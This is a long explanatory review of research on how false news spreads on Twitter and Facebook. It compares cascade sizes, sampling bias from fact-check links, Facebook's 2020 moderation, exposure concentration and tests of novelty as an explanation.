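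Juul and Ugander recommend reducing the infectiousness of false news instead. Ugander's main example was prompting people to think about accuracy before they share, which he likened to a mask mandate because people could still socialise. He also suggested teaching people to recognise dubious sources. He acknowledged that the comparison with disease has limits, since people decide whether to pass on an idea but not a virus. The recommendation appears in later modelling work, including *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process* (2024), which develops a counterpart to R for content that spreads among people with similar opinions.

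Targeting hubs or long chains would not separate true stories from false ones, but it may not affect both equally. Measures that reduce how many people see each post also lower R, and when R is near 1, the same percentage cut in R shrinks the more infectious stories by more. The table applies a 5 per cent cut to the two values used above.

| | R before | Average size before | R after | Average size after | Loss of reach |
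|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less infectious story | 0.90 | 10 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 31% |
| More infectious story | 0.95 | 20 | 0.9025 | 10.3 | 49% |

If false stories are more infectious, a platform that slowed all reposting would therefore reduce their reach more than that of true stories. True stories would still lose nearly a third of their audience in this example, and the slowdown would penalise any true story that people were especially keen to share.

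## Facebook rumours and the comments that corrected them

Four years before the Twitter study, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues at Facebook and Stanford compared true and false rumours on Facebook and found that the true ones had larger cascades (*Rumor Cascades*, 2014). They followed photos that people posted publicly in July and August 2013, along with shares of those photos. They also examined what happened after someone posted a correction in the comments, which Vosoughi and colleagues did not study.

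### More false rumours, but larger true ones

The researchers took 4,761 distinct rumours from Snopes and searched the comments on Facebook photos for links to the Snopes articles about them. They found 249,035 comments with these links, which led them to 16,672 cascades with about 62 million reposts. As in the Twitter study, they used the linked article's verdict on whether a rumour was true. Some commenters posted a link to warn a friend that a story was false, and others to confirm that an unlikely story was true.

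False rumours made up 62 per cent of the cascades and true ones only 9 per cent, with the rest mixed or undecided. Snopes also covered more false rumours than true ones, but by a much smaller margin, 45 per cent to 26. True rumours drew more reposts per upload, averaging 163 against 108 for false ones. If the proportions in the sample hold for all uploads, false rumours still collected about four and a half times as many reposts in total, because people uploaded them far more often.

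Like the Twitter study, the Facebook study compares false stories with true stories, not with corrections. On Twitter, however, the average false cascade was about five times as large as the average true one.

Other differences between the groups may have helped the true rumours spread. Pages, which are public accounts that anyone can follow, started 63 per cent of the true cascades but only 49 per cent of the false ones, so more of the true rumours probably began with a big audience. Reposts also varied by subject. Rumours in a category made up mostly of fake photos averaged 61 reposts per upload, while chain letters and motivational images averaged more than 250. This gap was much wider than the one between true and false rumours.

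Some rumours were hard to classify. In one large cascade, people shared a receipt from Cabela's, a sporting goods chain, with a medical tax that was blamed on Barack Obama's health care law. The charge came from a software error. Friggeri and colleagues counted the rumour as true because Snopes had confirmed several of its claims, although Snopes rated one of the rumour's more important conclusions false. HuffPost described the rumour as debunked when it covered the study.

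### The reply in note 22

Vosoughi and colleagues responded to the Facebook result in note 22 of their paper. They called it important but not definitive because the sample was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013, and because more shares do not necessarily mean deeper, broader or faster spread.

The Facebook sample had fewer cascades than the Twitter data but about 14 times as many reposts. Vosoughi and colleagues put the number of Facebook rumours at about 4,000, more than in their own data.

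Their point about timing is fair, since two months of 2013 can't represent a decade. But an increase in the number of false stories would not in itself make each cascade larger, and the two studies differ on the size of cascades.

Shares don't measure depth, breadth or speed, but this matters less because Juul and Ugander showed that true and false cascades of the same size hardly differ in those respects. The main difference to explain is size, which Friggeri and colleagues did measure. Their figure is labelled "shares per rumor" in the note, but it is shares per upload, which is equivalent to average cascade size on Twitter.

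### How small cascades go missing

The researchers' sampling method is a better reason to doubt the Facebook result. A cascade entered the sample only if someone posted a Snopes link in it, and a large cascade has many more places to post one than a small cascade does.

Suppose that every post in a cascade, including the original, has the same small chance p of receiving a link. The chance that one post receives none is 1 − p, and the chance that all n posts receive none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the cascade is therefore

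1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Friggeri and colleagues estimated p from cascades with more than 10,000 reposts, because almost all cascades of that size receive at least one link. Their estimate was 0.0030 for true rumours and 0.0035 for false ones. The table uses a p of 0.003 and an invented population of 11,100 cascades.

| Posts in the cascade | Chance of finding it | Cascades that exist | Cascades in the sample |
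|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 10,000 | 296 |
| 100 | 26% | 1,000 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 100 | 95 |

The average cascade in this population has 27 posts, but the average cascade in the sample has about 190, because the search missed 97 per cent of the smallest cascades and hardly any of the largest.

The actual sample was even more lopsided, with an average of about 3,750 reposts per cascade. The researchers estimated the figures of 163 and 108 by correcting for the missing cascades. In effect, each ten-post cascade they found represented about 30 they had missed.

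This correction assumes one value of p for all false rumours and another for all true ones, but p varied a great deal from story to story. A false rumour about how to recognise a two-way mirror received one Snopes link for every 104 reposts. The "money bags" chain letter, which promised money to people who passed it on, received one for every 1,387. At those rates, the chance of finding a cascade of 100 posts would be about 62 per cent for the mirror rumour and 7 per cent for the chain letter.

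The researchers also had to assume that small cascades attract links at the same rate as huge ones. *The strange truth about fiction*, their own summary (Adamic, Friggeri and colleagues, 2014), describes the sample as "heavily biased" and the correction as a rough estimate. They gave no margin of error for either average. The lead of true rumours on Facebook is therefore too uncertain to overturn the Twitter result, but it is a reason not to assume that result holds on every platform.

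### The same problem in other samples

Researchers who collect stories through fact-check links will miss any story that nobody answered with a link. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,841 misleading posts with more than 2.2 million comments. Almost all the posts had a comment that disputed them with reasons or evidence, but the team could identify a link to a fact-checking site under only 359. A search for such links would have missed about four fifths of the posts.

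Vosoughi and colleagues also started from fact-check links, but they then searched for copies of each story. This search also found small cascades, which is why their data contain so many posts that were never reposted. Their sample is therefore biased more in which stories it includes than in which cascades. An obscure story might never have received a fact-check link, because it had fewer chances to attract one than a story that many people posted and discussed.

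It is hard to say how this affects the comparison of true and false stories. If Twitter users were more likely to link to a fact-check when the story was false, as Facebook users were, a true story needed more attention to get into the sample. True stories would then look more popular than they were, and the study would understate falsehood's lead. But nobody has estimated p for the Twitter data, and the lead also appeared in the study's second sample, which did not depend on links.

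Excluding less-shared items can seriously distort a comparison. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, studied a Facebook dataset limited to links that at least 100 users had shared publicly. Of the links that a representative panel of Americans had clicked on in Facebook, the dataset contained 84 per cent of those to fake-news sites but only 50 per cent of those to other news sites. Fake-news sites received 10 per cent of all clicks in the dataset, compared with 2.5 per cent in the panel's own data. These figures concern low-credibility sources rather than individual false stories, but a sample of rumours that leaves out small cascades could be distorted in the same way.

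Fact-checkers also examine few true stories. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites research in which verdicts of true or mostly true made up 11 per cent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 per cent of Snopes's. Wack and Warren then looked at posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to check. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 per cent of the posts true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of its "true" verdicts. People seem to doubt many true posts that no fact-checker confirms, so the true stories in the Facebook and Twitter samples are a small and unusual selection.

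### What a Snopes link did

The Facebook study also offers early evidence on whether corrections slow the spread of a rumour. Friggeri and colleagues compared reposts of the same rumour that did and did not receive a Snopes link, and recorded which ones users deleted within 28 days. Reposts of false rumours were 4.4 times as likely to be deleted if they had received a link (margin of error 3.7 to 5.2).

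Deletions were also more common after links to mixed verdicts, and perhaps after links to true ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Friggeri suggested to HuffPost that people want to share something new with their friends, and that the link may have shown that the story was old.

The researchers did not randomly assign links to reposts, so the links may not have caused all of the extra deletions. One of the largest differences was for a false rumour about photos of Trayvon Martin, a teenager whose killing led to a widely discussed criminal trial. Some versions mistook a picture of a rapper for Martin, which may have embarrassed the people who had shared it. Others may have deleted their posts because their friends were arguing with them about the trial.

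Friggeri and colleagues also found that, among reposts that eventually received a link, those that received it early were especially likely to be deleted. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a post can't receive a link after its owner has deleted it. The posts with late links had therefore already survived for some time.

For posts that stayed up, the link had little lasting effect on how often people reposted them. Reposting of false rumours peaked in the ten minutes before the link appeared and then fell. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since a burst of attention brings both comments and reposts and then fades. Reposting of true rumours peaked when the link appeared.

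The first link came after a median of 1.3 hours, and 51.9 per cent of the further reposts of these false posts came after it. The correction therefore usually arrived before much of the reposting, so lateness alone does not explain its weak effect. The figure does not prove that the link had no effect. The median further repost came 1.9 hours after the post it was copied from, so about half or more would have come after the link even if nobody had read it.

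### Why the cascade went on

Each repost on Facebook had its own comments. If Ana and Ben both reposted a photo and someone put a Snopes link under Ana's copy, people who saw Ben's copy would not see the link. Only about 3.5 of every 1,000 reposts of a false rumour received a Snopes link.

A rough calculation shows that those few links could do little to limit a rumour's spread. A false rumour with an infectiousness (R) of 0.95 produces an average cascade of 20 users. If links appeared under a random 0.35 per cent of posts, and each link instantly stopped all further reposts from that post, R would fall to about 0.947 and the average cascade to just under 19 users. Links under posts with unusually large audiences would do more, but real links came later and did not stop every repost.

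A cascade could collect hundreds of corrections and keep growing. The rumour about two-way mirrors received 1,346 Snopes links and still reached 140,000 reposts. Adamic and colleagues concluded that corrections led some people to retract their posts but left the spread of the rumours "largely unaffected".

People who saw a corrected post may not have seen the correction. Friggeri and colleagues suggested that many users reposted without reading the comments, that newer comments were easier to see than the correction, or that some people noticed the correction and ignored it. They didn't test which explanation was right.

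In the sample that Zhang and colleagues studied, half of the misleading posts received a comment disputing them with reasons or evidence within about six minutes, usually hours before anyone wrote a Community Note. The researchers did not measure whether these comments reduced reposting. Grok also answers quickly when a user asks it to check a post, but Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that the chatbot's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked.

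More comments would not necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment in *Social Correction on Social Media* (Vithanage and Ransom, 2025), participants were more cautious about disputing posts than endorsing them, although they were better at choosing which posts to dispute. Corrections from other users can also do harm. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Stoeckel and colleagues in which such corrections lowered belief in true news as well as false.

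### The hoax about Facebook fees

A correction could spread on its own if people passed it on as eagerly as the rumour. Friggeri and colleagues compared the two directly in a 2011 hoax. Facebook did not yet have a button for sharing posts, so people copied the text and pasted it into their own status updates. The message claimed that Facebook would soon start charging its users, that those who copied the message would keep their accounts free and see their icon turn blue, and that everyone else would lose their accounts.

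In September 2011, as a new wave of the hoax circulated, Facebook posted a denial, which ABC News quoted in *Facebook Will Always Be Free, Company Says* (2011): "It's free and always will be." Some users warned others not to copy and paste such messages, while others wrote parodies. In the most popular parody, users could keep their accounts free by posting a video of themselves dancing the Macarena naked on the dining room table. It ended with "it must be true because someone on Facebook I hardly know told me".

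| Message | Copies |
|---|---|
| The original hoax | 12.7 million |
| Plain debunkings | about 5,000 |
| The three most popular parodies | 8.6 million |

The hoax had about 2,500 copies for each copy of a plain debunking. The real gap was probably smaller, because the researchers found posts by searching for phrases such as "copy and paste" and "repost", which would have missed anyone who debunked the hoax in their own words without asking others to pass the message on. But this would not explain why the parodies did so much better than the debunkings the search did find.

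People had a reason to copy the hoax, since copying it took a few seconds and seemed to protect their accounts. Sharing a plain debunking offered no such protection, was useful only to people who had seen the hoax or might see it, and could make the sender look like a scold. The parodies were funny even to people who didn't need correcting, and they kept the instruction to pass the message on.

About 65 per cent of the people who posted the most popular parody had at least one friend who had posted the hoax. This fits the idea that a joke about a rumour appeals most to people who have seen the rumour. But Friggeri and colleagues do not give the same figure for other users, and it may have been high for them too, because 12.7 million copies were in circulation. The counts also do not show how many people stopped believing the hoax because of a parody.

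The "money bags" chain letter suggests a similar explanation. It claimed that the current month had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, which happened only once every 823 years, and that passing the message on would bring money. Such months occur about once a year. Hundreds of people posted corrections, but these did not spread, and the researchers noted that they came with no promise of money. People did change the name of the month to keep the letter up to date. That correction could spread because it kept the promised reward, but the false figure of 823 years remained through every change.

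These are only two examples, and corrections do not always spread more slowly than rumours. Denials outpaced rumours in the hostage crisis that Zeng, Starbird and Spiro studied, perhaps because a denial in an emergency is useful news that people have as much reason to pass on as the rumour.

The fee hoax also kept circulating despite corrections. Snopes first debunked the claim in 2009 and returned to it in 2020. In October 2022, according to Snopes' *‘Facebook Will Start Charging This Summer’ Is an Old Hoax*, users were again pasting almost the same text, including the promise that their icons would turn blue.

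## What changes when all news is counted

The fact-checked samples from Twitter and Facebook leave out most of what people post, including most true news. Researchers need a platform's own records to compare false posts with everything else in the feed.

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let 17 outside academics study that year's American presidential election with its own researchers. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers. One of these papers, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), follows posts from July 2020 to the start of February 2021.

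### A billion posts on Facebook

The study covered just over a billion public and private posts from the United States with at least one repost. To protect privacy, the researchers saw individual cascades only for posts with at least 100 reposts. These 12.1 million cascades were 1.2 per cent of the total but drew more than half the views.

Facebook records whose copy of a post a user reposted, so González-Bailón and colleagues did not have to infer who reposted from whom using follower lists, as researchers on Twitter do. Their trees still miss anyone who copied and pasted a post. If someone saw a post from three friends, the tree shows only the friend whose copy that person reposted. The researchers also had view counts for each cascade, so they could measure its audience as well as how many people passed it on.

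They counted a post as false if one of Facebook's partner fact-checkers had rated it false, or if it matched a post with that rating. Among these posts, a video of a woman complaining that poll workers were handing out Sharpie pens to invalidate ballots drew 115,000 reposts, and a block of text claiming that Kamala Harris supported abortion up to the moment of birth drew 468,000.

About 114,000 of the large cascades were rated false and only about 2,200 were rated true. Some 12 million were unrated. The unrated posts include jokes, celebrity photos and journalism, as well as any false posts the fact-checkers missed. The table gives figures from the study's supplement.

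| | Rated false | Rated true | All large cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reposts | 682 | 1,626 | 919 |
| Median reposts | 247 | 187 | 215 |
| Average depth | 12.2 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Median maximum breadth | 53 | 47 | 125 |
| Average structural virality | 7.7 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

False cascades were smaller than the rest on average, although the median false cascade was slightly larger. Few false posts became very large, and the top 5 per cent of false cascades started at 1,145 reposts, compared with 2,477 for the top 5 per cent of all large cascades.

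False posts also reached fewer people. On Pages, 10.6 per cent of false posts got at least 100,000 views, compared with 24.4 per cent of all posts. For posts from ordinary users, the figures were 2.7 and 8.2 per cent.

The false cascades gained reposts more slowly than other cascades but reached a given depth about twice as fast. They moved quickly away from the original poster, with few people reposting at each step. The result on speed conflicts with the Twitter study's, but González-Bailón and colleagues compared false posts with political posts and with all posts, not with the few that fact-checkers had rated true.

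Juul and Ugander found that true and false cascades of equal size on Twitter looked alike. On Facebook, false cascades were still much deeper than other cascades of the same size, with an average depth of 12.1 against 7.2. But when the researchers matched false posts with posts rated true, the average depths were 11.2 for false posts and 12.0 for true ones, and the other measures of shape were also close. Posts that fact-checkers had rated, whether true or false, therefore had longer, narrower cascades than posts they had not rated. The group of true posts is small and unusual, so this is limited evidence, but it agrees with Juul and Ugander's finding.

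### What Facebook's rules did to the cascades

Ordinary users started 89 per cent of the large false cascades, whereas Pages started more than half of all large cascades. This explains much of the difference in shape. A Page can have any number of followers (CNN's has about 40 million), but Facebook caps a user's friends at 5,000, and the median American user had 273. A user's post therefore has to be reshared many times in succession to reach a large audience. Among cascades of equal size, those started by users had an average depth of 10.8, compared with 4.4 for those started by Pages, whatever the posts were about.

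González-Bailón and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for who started each cascade, whether it was political, and the age and politics of the people in it. False cascades were still deeper than comparable ones, and they were also larger, but the remaining difference in depth was less than a quarter of the difference between Pages and users on a logarithmic scale. False posts can therefore do worse than the average post but better than similar posts in the same data.

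González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook's penalties pushed false news toward ordinary users. After a Page received two "strikes" from fact-checkers within 90 days, or a group received three, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. Individual users did not face the same penalties until 2021. The researchers suggest testing their explanation by checking whether false cascades became shallower after that change.

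Facebook also added emergency measures around the election, including a "virality circuit breaker" that slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites. Between July and December, the number of large false cascades fell by about 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for political cascades and 30 per cent for all large ones. Daily views of large false cascades fell from around 50 million to almost none just before election day, jumped the day after, and fell again later in November. The number of large false cascades rose roughly tenfold in early to mid-December, as Facebook withdrew many of the measures.

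Moderation is a plausible cause, since Americans are unlikely to have lost interest in politics in the weeks before a bitterly contested election. But the only evidence for it is the timing. Meta did not give the academics a full list of what it had done, so they compiled one from leaked documents and journalism.

Moderation also complicates the comparison with Twitter. Facebook showed posts to fewer people after they were rated false, which partly explains why the rated posts in the study spread slowly. False posts that nobody rated may have spread differently.

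### The same user's posts on seven platforms

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Instead of using fact-checked claims, they judged each post by the site it linked to, using a list that combines six sets of expert ratings and scores 11,520 websites from 0 to 1. Infowars is near the bottom and Reuters near the top.

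A simple comparison of posts linking to reputable and dubious sites would mislead, because the people who post them differ. Suppose Ana has a large following and posts nine links to reputable sites, each of which gets 100 likes and reposts, and one link to a dubious site, which gets 107. Ben has a small following and posts one reputable link, which gets 10 likes and reposts, and nine dubious ones, which average 10.7.

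| | Reputable links | Dubious links |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's average | 100 | 107 |
| Ben's average | 10 | 10.7 |
| Average of all posts | 91 | 20.3 |

Across both accounts, reputable links appear more than four times as popular as dubious ones, although Ana and Ben each do 7 per cent better with dubious links. The overall average mostly reflects Ana's larger following. Mosleh and colleagues therefore compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, which removes the effect of follower numbers, writing skill and any other fixed feature of the account.

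On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reposts than the same user's links to better ones. Across the platforms combined, links to the worst sites got roughly 7 per cent more likes and reposts than links to the best. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking by popularity can't be the whole explanation. Political lean had no such consistent effect, as conservative news did better on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones.

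The 7 per cent difference is small. People still posted far more links to high-quality sites, and those links collected far more likes and reposts in total. Much of the gap seems to come from weak responses to a few famous outlets, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and less of it from unusual enthusiasm for dubious sites. On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, the link between quality and views was a fifth as strong as the link between quality and engagement.

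One limitation of this method is that people who post only reputable links, or only dubious ones, have almost no influence on the result. The method also cannot control for differences between the posts themselves. A user may add an angrier comment to a dubious link or choose it because its subject is more exciting. Finally, a low rating applies to the whole website, which may publish many true stories.

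### Why the studies disagree

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, found the reverse of the 2018 result on the same platform. Among posts that volunteers judged in Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, those they called misleading drew fewer reposts than those they called not misleading. The volunteers chose what to judge and tended to pick posts from accounts with large followings, while professional fact-checkers more often examine claims from obscure accounts.

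The table sets these studies beside the two earlier ones. None of them compares a false story with its correction.

| Study | What counted as false | Compared with | Result for false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosoughi and colleagues, Twitter | Stories that fact-checkers rated false | Stories they rated true | Larger and faster cascades |
| Friggeri and colleagues, Facebook | Rumours that Snopes rated false | Rumours it rated true | Fewer reposts per upload |
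| Drolsbach and Pröllochs, Twitter | Posts that volunteers called misleading | Posts they called not misleading | Fewer reposts |
| González-Bailón and colleagues, Facebook | Posts that fact-checkers rated false, and copies | All posts with 100 or more reposts | Smaller on average, slower and deeper |
| González-Bailón and colleagues, Facebook | The same | Posts that fact-checkers rated true | Similar shape; lower average size but higher median |
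| Mosleh and colleagues, seven platforms | Links to low-quality sites | The same user's links to high-quality sites | About 7% more engagement |

Much of the disagreement comes from what false news was compared with, shown in the third column. The Facebook study compared false posts with everything posted by CNN and the most popular celebrities, so it is not surprising that they did worse than average. The 2018 Twitter study compared false stories with true stories doubtful enough to need checking. Mosleh and colleagues compared posts from the same account with each other, which removed the celebrities' advantage, and unreliable news again had a small lead.

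The definition of "false" can also reverse a result within one study. When González-Bailón and colleagues analyzed posts from sources that fact-checkers had caught publishing falsehoods at least twice, rather than posts that were themselves false, the cascades grew by broadcasting instead. Only about 16,000 of the 114,000 false cascades came from such sources. Most false posts came from ordinary users and contained no link, so a list of unreliable websites would have missed them.

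The 2018 pattern therefore does not extend to everything people post. There is better evidence that an unreliable item tends to get somewhat more response than a reliable one from the same account. That evidence is still correlational, and rules such as Facebook's can outweigh the tendency.

### How much of the feed is unreliable

The most complete figures come from another paper in the Meta collaboration, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). It measured what all active American adults on the two platforms saw from low-credibility sources, meaning Pages, groups, websites and Instagram accounts that had repeatedly published misinformation. For the median user, these sources supplied 1.1 per cent of the content on Facebook and 0.1 per cent on Instagram.

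These are shares of everything in the feed, including friends' photos, and low-credibility sources would make up a higher share of news alone. Exposure also varies widely between people. According to the trade publication AdNews, in *Study: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), 23 per cent of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, accounted for 80 per cent of all exposure. Low-credibility sources made up at least 14 per cent of what the top 2.5 per cent of users saw. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, reported in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the figure for these users was about 60 per cent when counting only political and social content from Pages and groups.

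Older figures for Twitter look much higher than the Meta figures because they are shares of the links people posted about an election, not of everything people saw. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, examined 30.7 million posts that mentioned a presidential candidate and linked to a news site. Ten per cent of the links led to sites known for fabricated news or conspiracy theories, and the figure rose to 25 per cent with "extremely biased" sites included.

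The Meta figures are also likely to be too low. A source counted only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice, and Rizoiu notes that Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, though software then applied their verdicts to many more posts. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers had flagged. That estimate may not hold for other subjects, but it shows how much a count based on fact-checks can miss.

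The data are now six years old, and Facebook has changed since. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78 per cent over those years, and especially sharply for low-quality sources. Reactions rose again in early 2025, most of all for low-quality sources. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States that April. The share of low-credibility content on Facebook today could therefore be well above or below the 2020 figure.

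### The few who do most of the sharing

Sharing is even more concentrated than exposure. The platform-wide data did not identify individuals, so González-Bailón and colleagues used a panel of users who had agreed to let researchers track their activity. They estimated that about 1 per cent of users produced most of the reposts of false content. A small minority also produced most reposts of other content, but reposts of false content were more concentrated. People who took part in false cascades were older and much more conservative than the average for all cascades.

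Bovet and Makse counted about 205,000 Twitter users who linked to fake-news sites in 2016, 5 per cent of their sample. These users posted an average of 14.6 such links each, compared with about six for users who linked to centrist outlets. Some of the users who linked to fake news were probably automated. Those who did so through unofficial apps, which bots often use, averaged about 80 posts. González-Bailón and colleagues cite similar findings in later research on "supersharers", including Baribi-Bartov and colleagues (2024), and suggest that many supersharers want to spread misinformation as widely as they can.

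In their 2018 study, Vosoughi and colleagues drew a conclusion about human nature, that false stories spread further because people are more likely to spread them. But a small number of very active people could produce the same result even if most users had no preference for false news, or never reposted news at all.

A few sharers can still reach many people. González-Bailón and colleagues write that millions of Facebook users saw misinformation through chains of reposts this minority started. Low-credibility sources, which are mostly Pages and websites, depended less on such chains. AdNews reports that most exposure to these sources came from accounts users had chosen to follow, not from reposts or recommendations.

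### From seeing to believing

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also tested whether seeing less of this material changes what people think. From late September to late December 2020, they removed posts by low-credibility sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram, which cut exposure in those feeds by about 70 per cent. They compared the two halves on ten outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, trust in the media and political polarisation. They found no measurable effect on any of them, even among people who had seen a lot of such content beforehand.

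Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the change the researchers made, but that change was small in absolute terms. According to AdNews, average daily views of low-credibility sources on Facebook fell from 5.6 to 2.6, out of roughly 250 posts a day. This drop of about 54 per cent is smaller than the 70 per cent drop in the feed, presumably because people also saw these sources elsewhere on the platform. Three months is also a short time to shift beliefs built up over decades.

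Rizoiu raises further objections. Facebook's emergency measures were already reducing falsehoods for everyone during part of the experiment, so the comparison group also saw fewer than usual. The participants had volunteered and may differ from people who would refuse. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements ran through Meta's systems. He still calls the study "good science" and mainly criticizes the conclusions that platforms might draw from it.

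Other experiments from the 2020 collaboration suggest the same thing. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed reposts from people's Facebook feeds and detected no effect on beliefs or opinions. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, had people leave the platforms before the election. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced belief in misinformation, but it also reduced knowledge of general news, because people who stop using social media lose the true news there as well as the false.

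Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied ordinary social media use rather than an experimental change in it. He combined two large surveys, one on the 2020 election and one on the pandemic, with records of participants' online activity. Each survey questioned the same people repeatedly, so he could compare people with one another and also compare each person's results over time. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

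Garrett's analysis covers all social media use, most of which has nothing to do with false news, so it could miss a harmful effect of the part that does. People may also change their social media habits for reasons that affect their beliefs. His result is good evidence that social media do not make the average American much worse at recognising falsehoods, but it is less informative about heavy consumers of falsehoods.

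One recent experiment did find an effect. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X timelines. Participants became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less low-credibility content. This need not contradict the Meta experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, which removed different content. Facebook exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, so their Pages probably stayed in participants' feeds.

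Averages can also miss an effect on a small number of people. If low-credibility sources persuade one user in 1,000 of a false claim, removing those sources from the feeds of 8,000 people would change the minds of about eight, far too few for the experiment's survey to distinguish from no effect. Across the 231 million American accounts in the Facebook data, the same rate would mean 231,000 people persuaded.

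The users most likely to be affected are also the hardest to study. The top 2.5 per cent by exposure are nearly six million Facebook accounts, but an experiment of this size would include only a few hundred such people if volunteers resemble other users. Rizoiu notes that the estimates for heavy consumers were less precise. Timing may also matter, because many people can see the same falsehood within a few days even when average exposure over several months is low. Views of false posts jumped the day after the election, when claims of a stolen vote were spreading.

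## Tests of novelty and emotion as explanations

A small group of people may do most of the sharing of false news, but that would not explain why they, or anyone else, would share a false story more readily than a true one. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that the false stories on Twitter were newer to the people who saw them. New information is often useful because it changes what people think about the world, and sharing it makes the sender look well informed. The team tested this idea on the stories and the replies to them. Like most later research on the question, their tests compare false stories with true ones and do not cover corrections.

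### Measuring novelty

The researchers sampled 4,769 users, of whom 3,870 had reposted a false story and 899 a true one. They also randomly sampled 24,577 posts from accounts these users followed, which the users could have seen in the 60 days before the repost.

They then ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. "Senate", "vote" and "poll" might form one topic. The model had 200 topics, so each post became a list of 200 proportions that added up to 1.

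To see how far a story departed from what its sharer had been reading, the team compared the two mixtures. One of their measures was the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(i) is the share of topic i in one mixture and Q(i) is its share in the other, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

where Σ means adding up the results for all topics and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 when the mixtures are identical, and it is large when P gives a lot of weight to topics that are rare in Q.

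Suppose there are only two topics, politics and sport, and Ana's feed has been 90 per cent politics and 10 per cent sport. A post that is 80 per cent politics and 20 per cent sport is familiar to her. Its divergence from her feed is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.04. A post that is 20 per cent politics and 80 per cent sport scores 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.36.

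The result depends on which mixture comes first. If Ana's feed is P and the novel post is Q, the divergence is about 1.15. Vosoughi and colleagues averaged the two directions, which gives 1.25 for the novel post and still 0.04 for the familiar one. They also used two other measures of distance. The table shows the scores of Ana's two posts on all three measures, along with the actual gap between false and true stories on Twitter, again given as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

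| Measure | Ana's familiar post | Ana's novel post | Gap between false and true stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.433 |
| Information uniqueness (1 minus the cosine similarity) | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.457 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.415 |

False stories were more novel than true ones on every measure, and the differences were about three times as large as the difference in cascade size (0.134).

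However, a topic model measures what a post is about, which may have little to do with whether its claim is new. For a user who reads mostly about politics, an invented report that the Pope has endorsed a candidate would score as fairly familiar, while an accurate but routine football result would score as novel. The sample of earlier posts was also small, with about five per user to represent two months of reading. This makes each score unreliable but doesn't obviously favour false stories over true ones.

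A more serious problem is that the users had reposted every story in the test. The comparison shows that the false stories they reposted were further from their usual reading than the true ones. To find out whether novelty makes people share, researchers would also need stories that the same users saw but did not repost. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets". They also did not add novelty to the regression that made a falsehood 70 per cent more likely to be reposted. Adding it would have helped test the explanation, because that figure should shrink if novelty accounts for falsehood's lead.

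### Novelty and surprise

Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) tested novelty more directly in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*. They began with 223 Twitter posts about political events from politically neutral media. New posts about an event received fewer reposts as more time passed since the first post about it. This fits the novelty explanation, but Twitter may also have shown fresh posts to more people.

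The researchers then ran two experiments, one with roughly 230 people and the other with 300. Participants first read invented evidence on an unfamiliar question, such as whether people who take risks make good firefighters. Each then played an editorial assistant deciding whether to forward two more pieces of information to the editor. This information either supported or contradicted what the participant had learned, and was either new or repeated.

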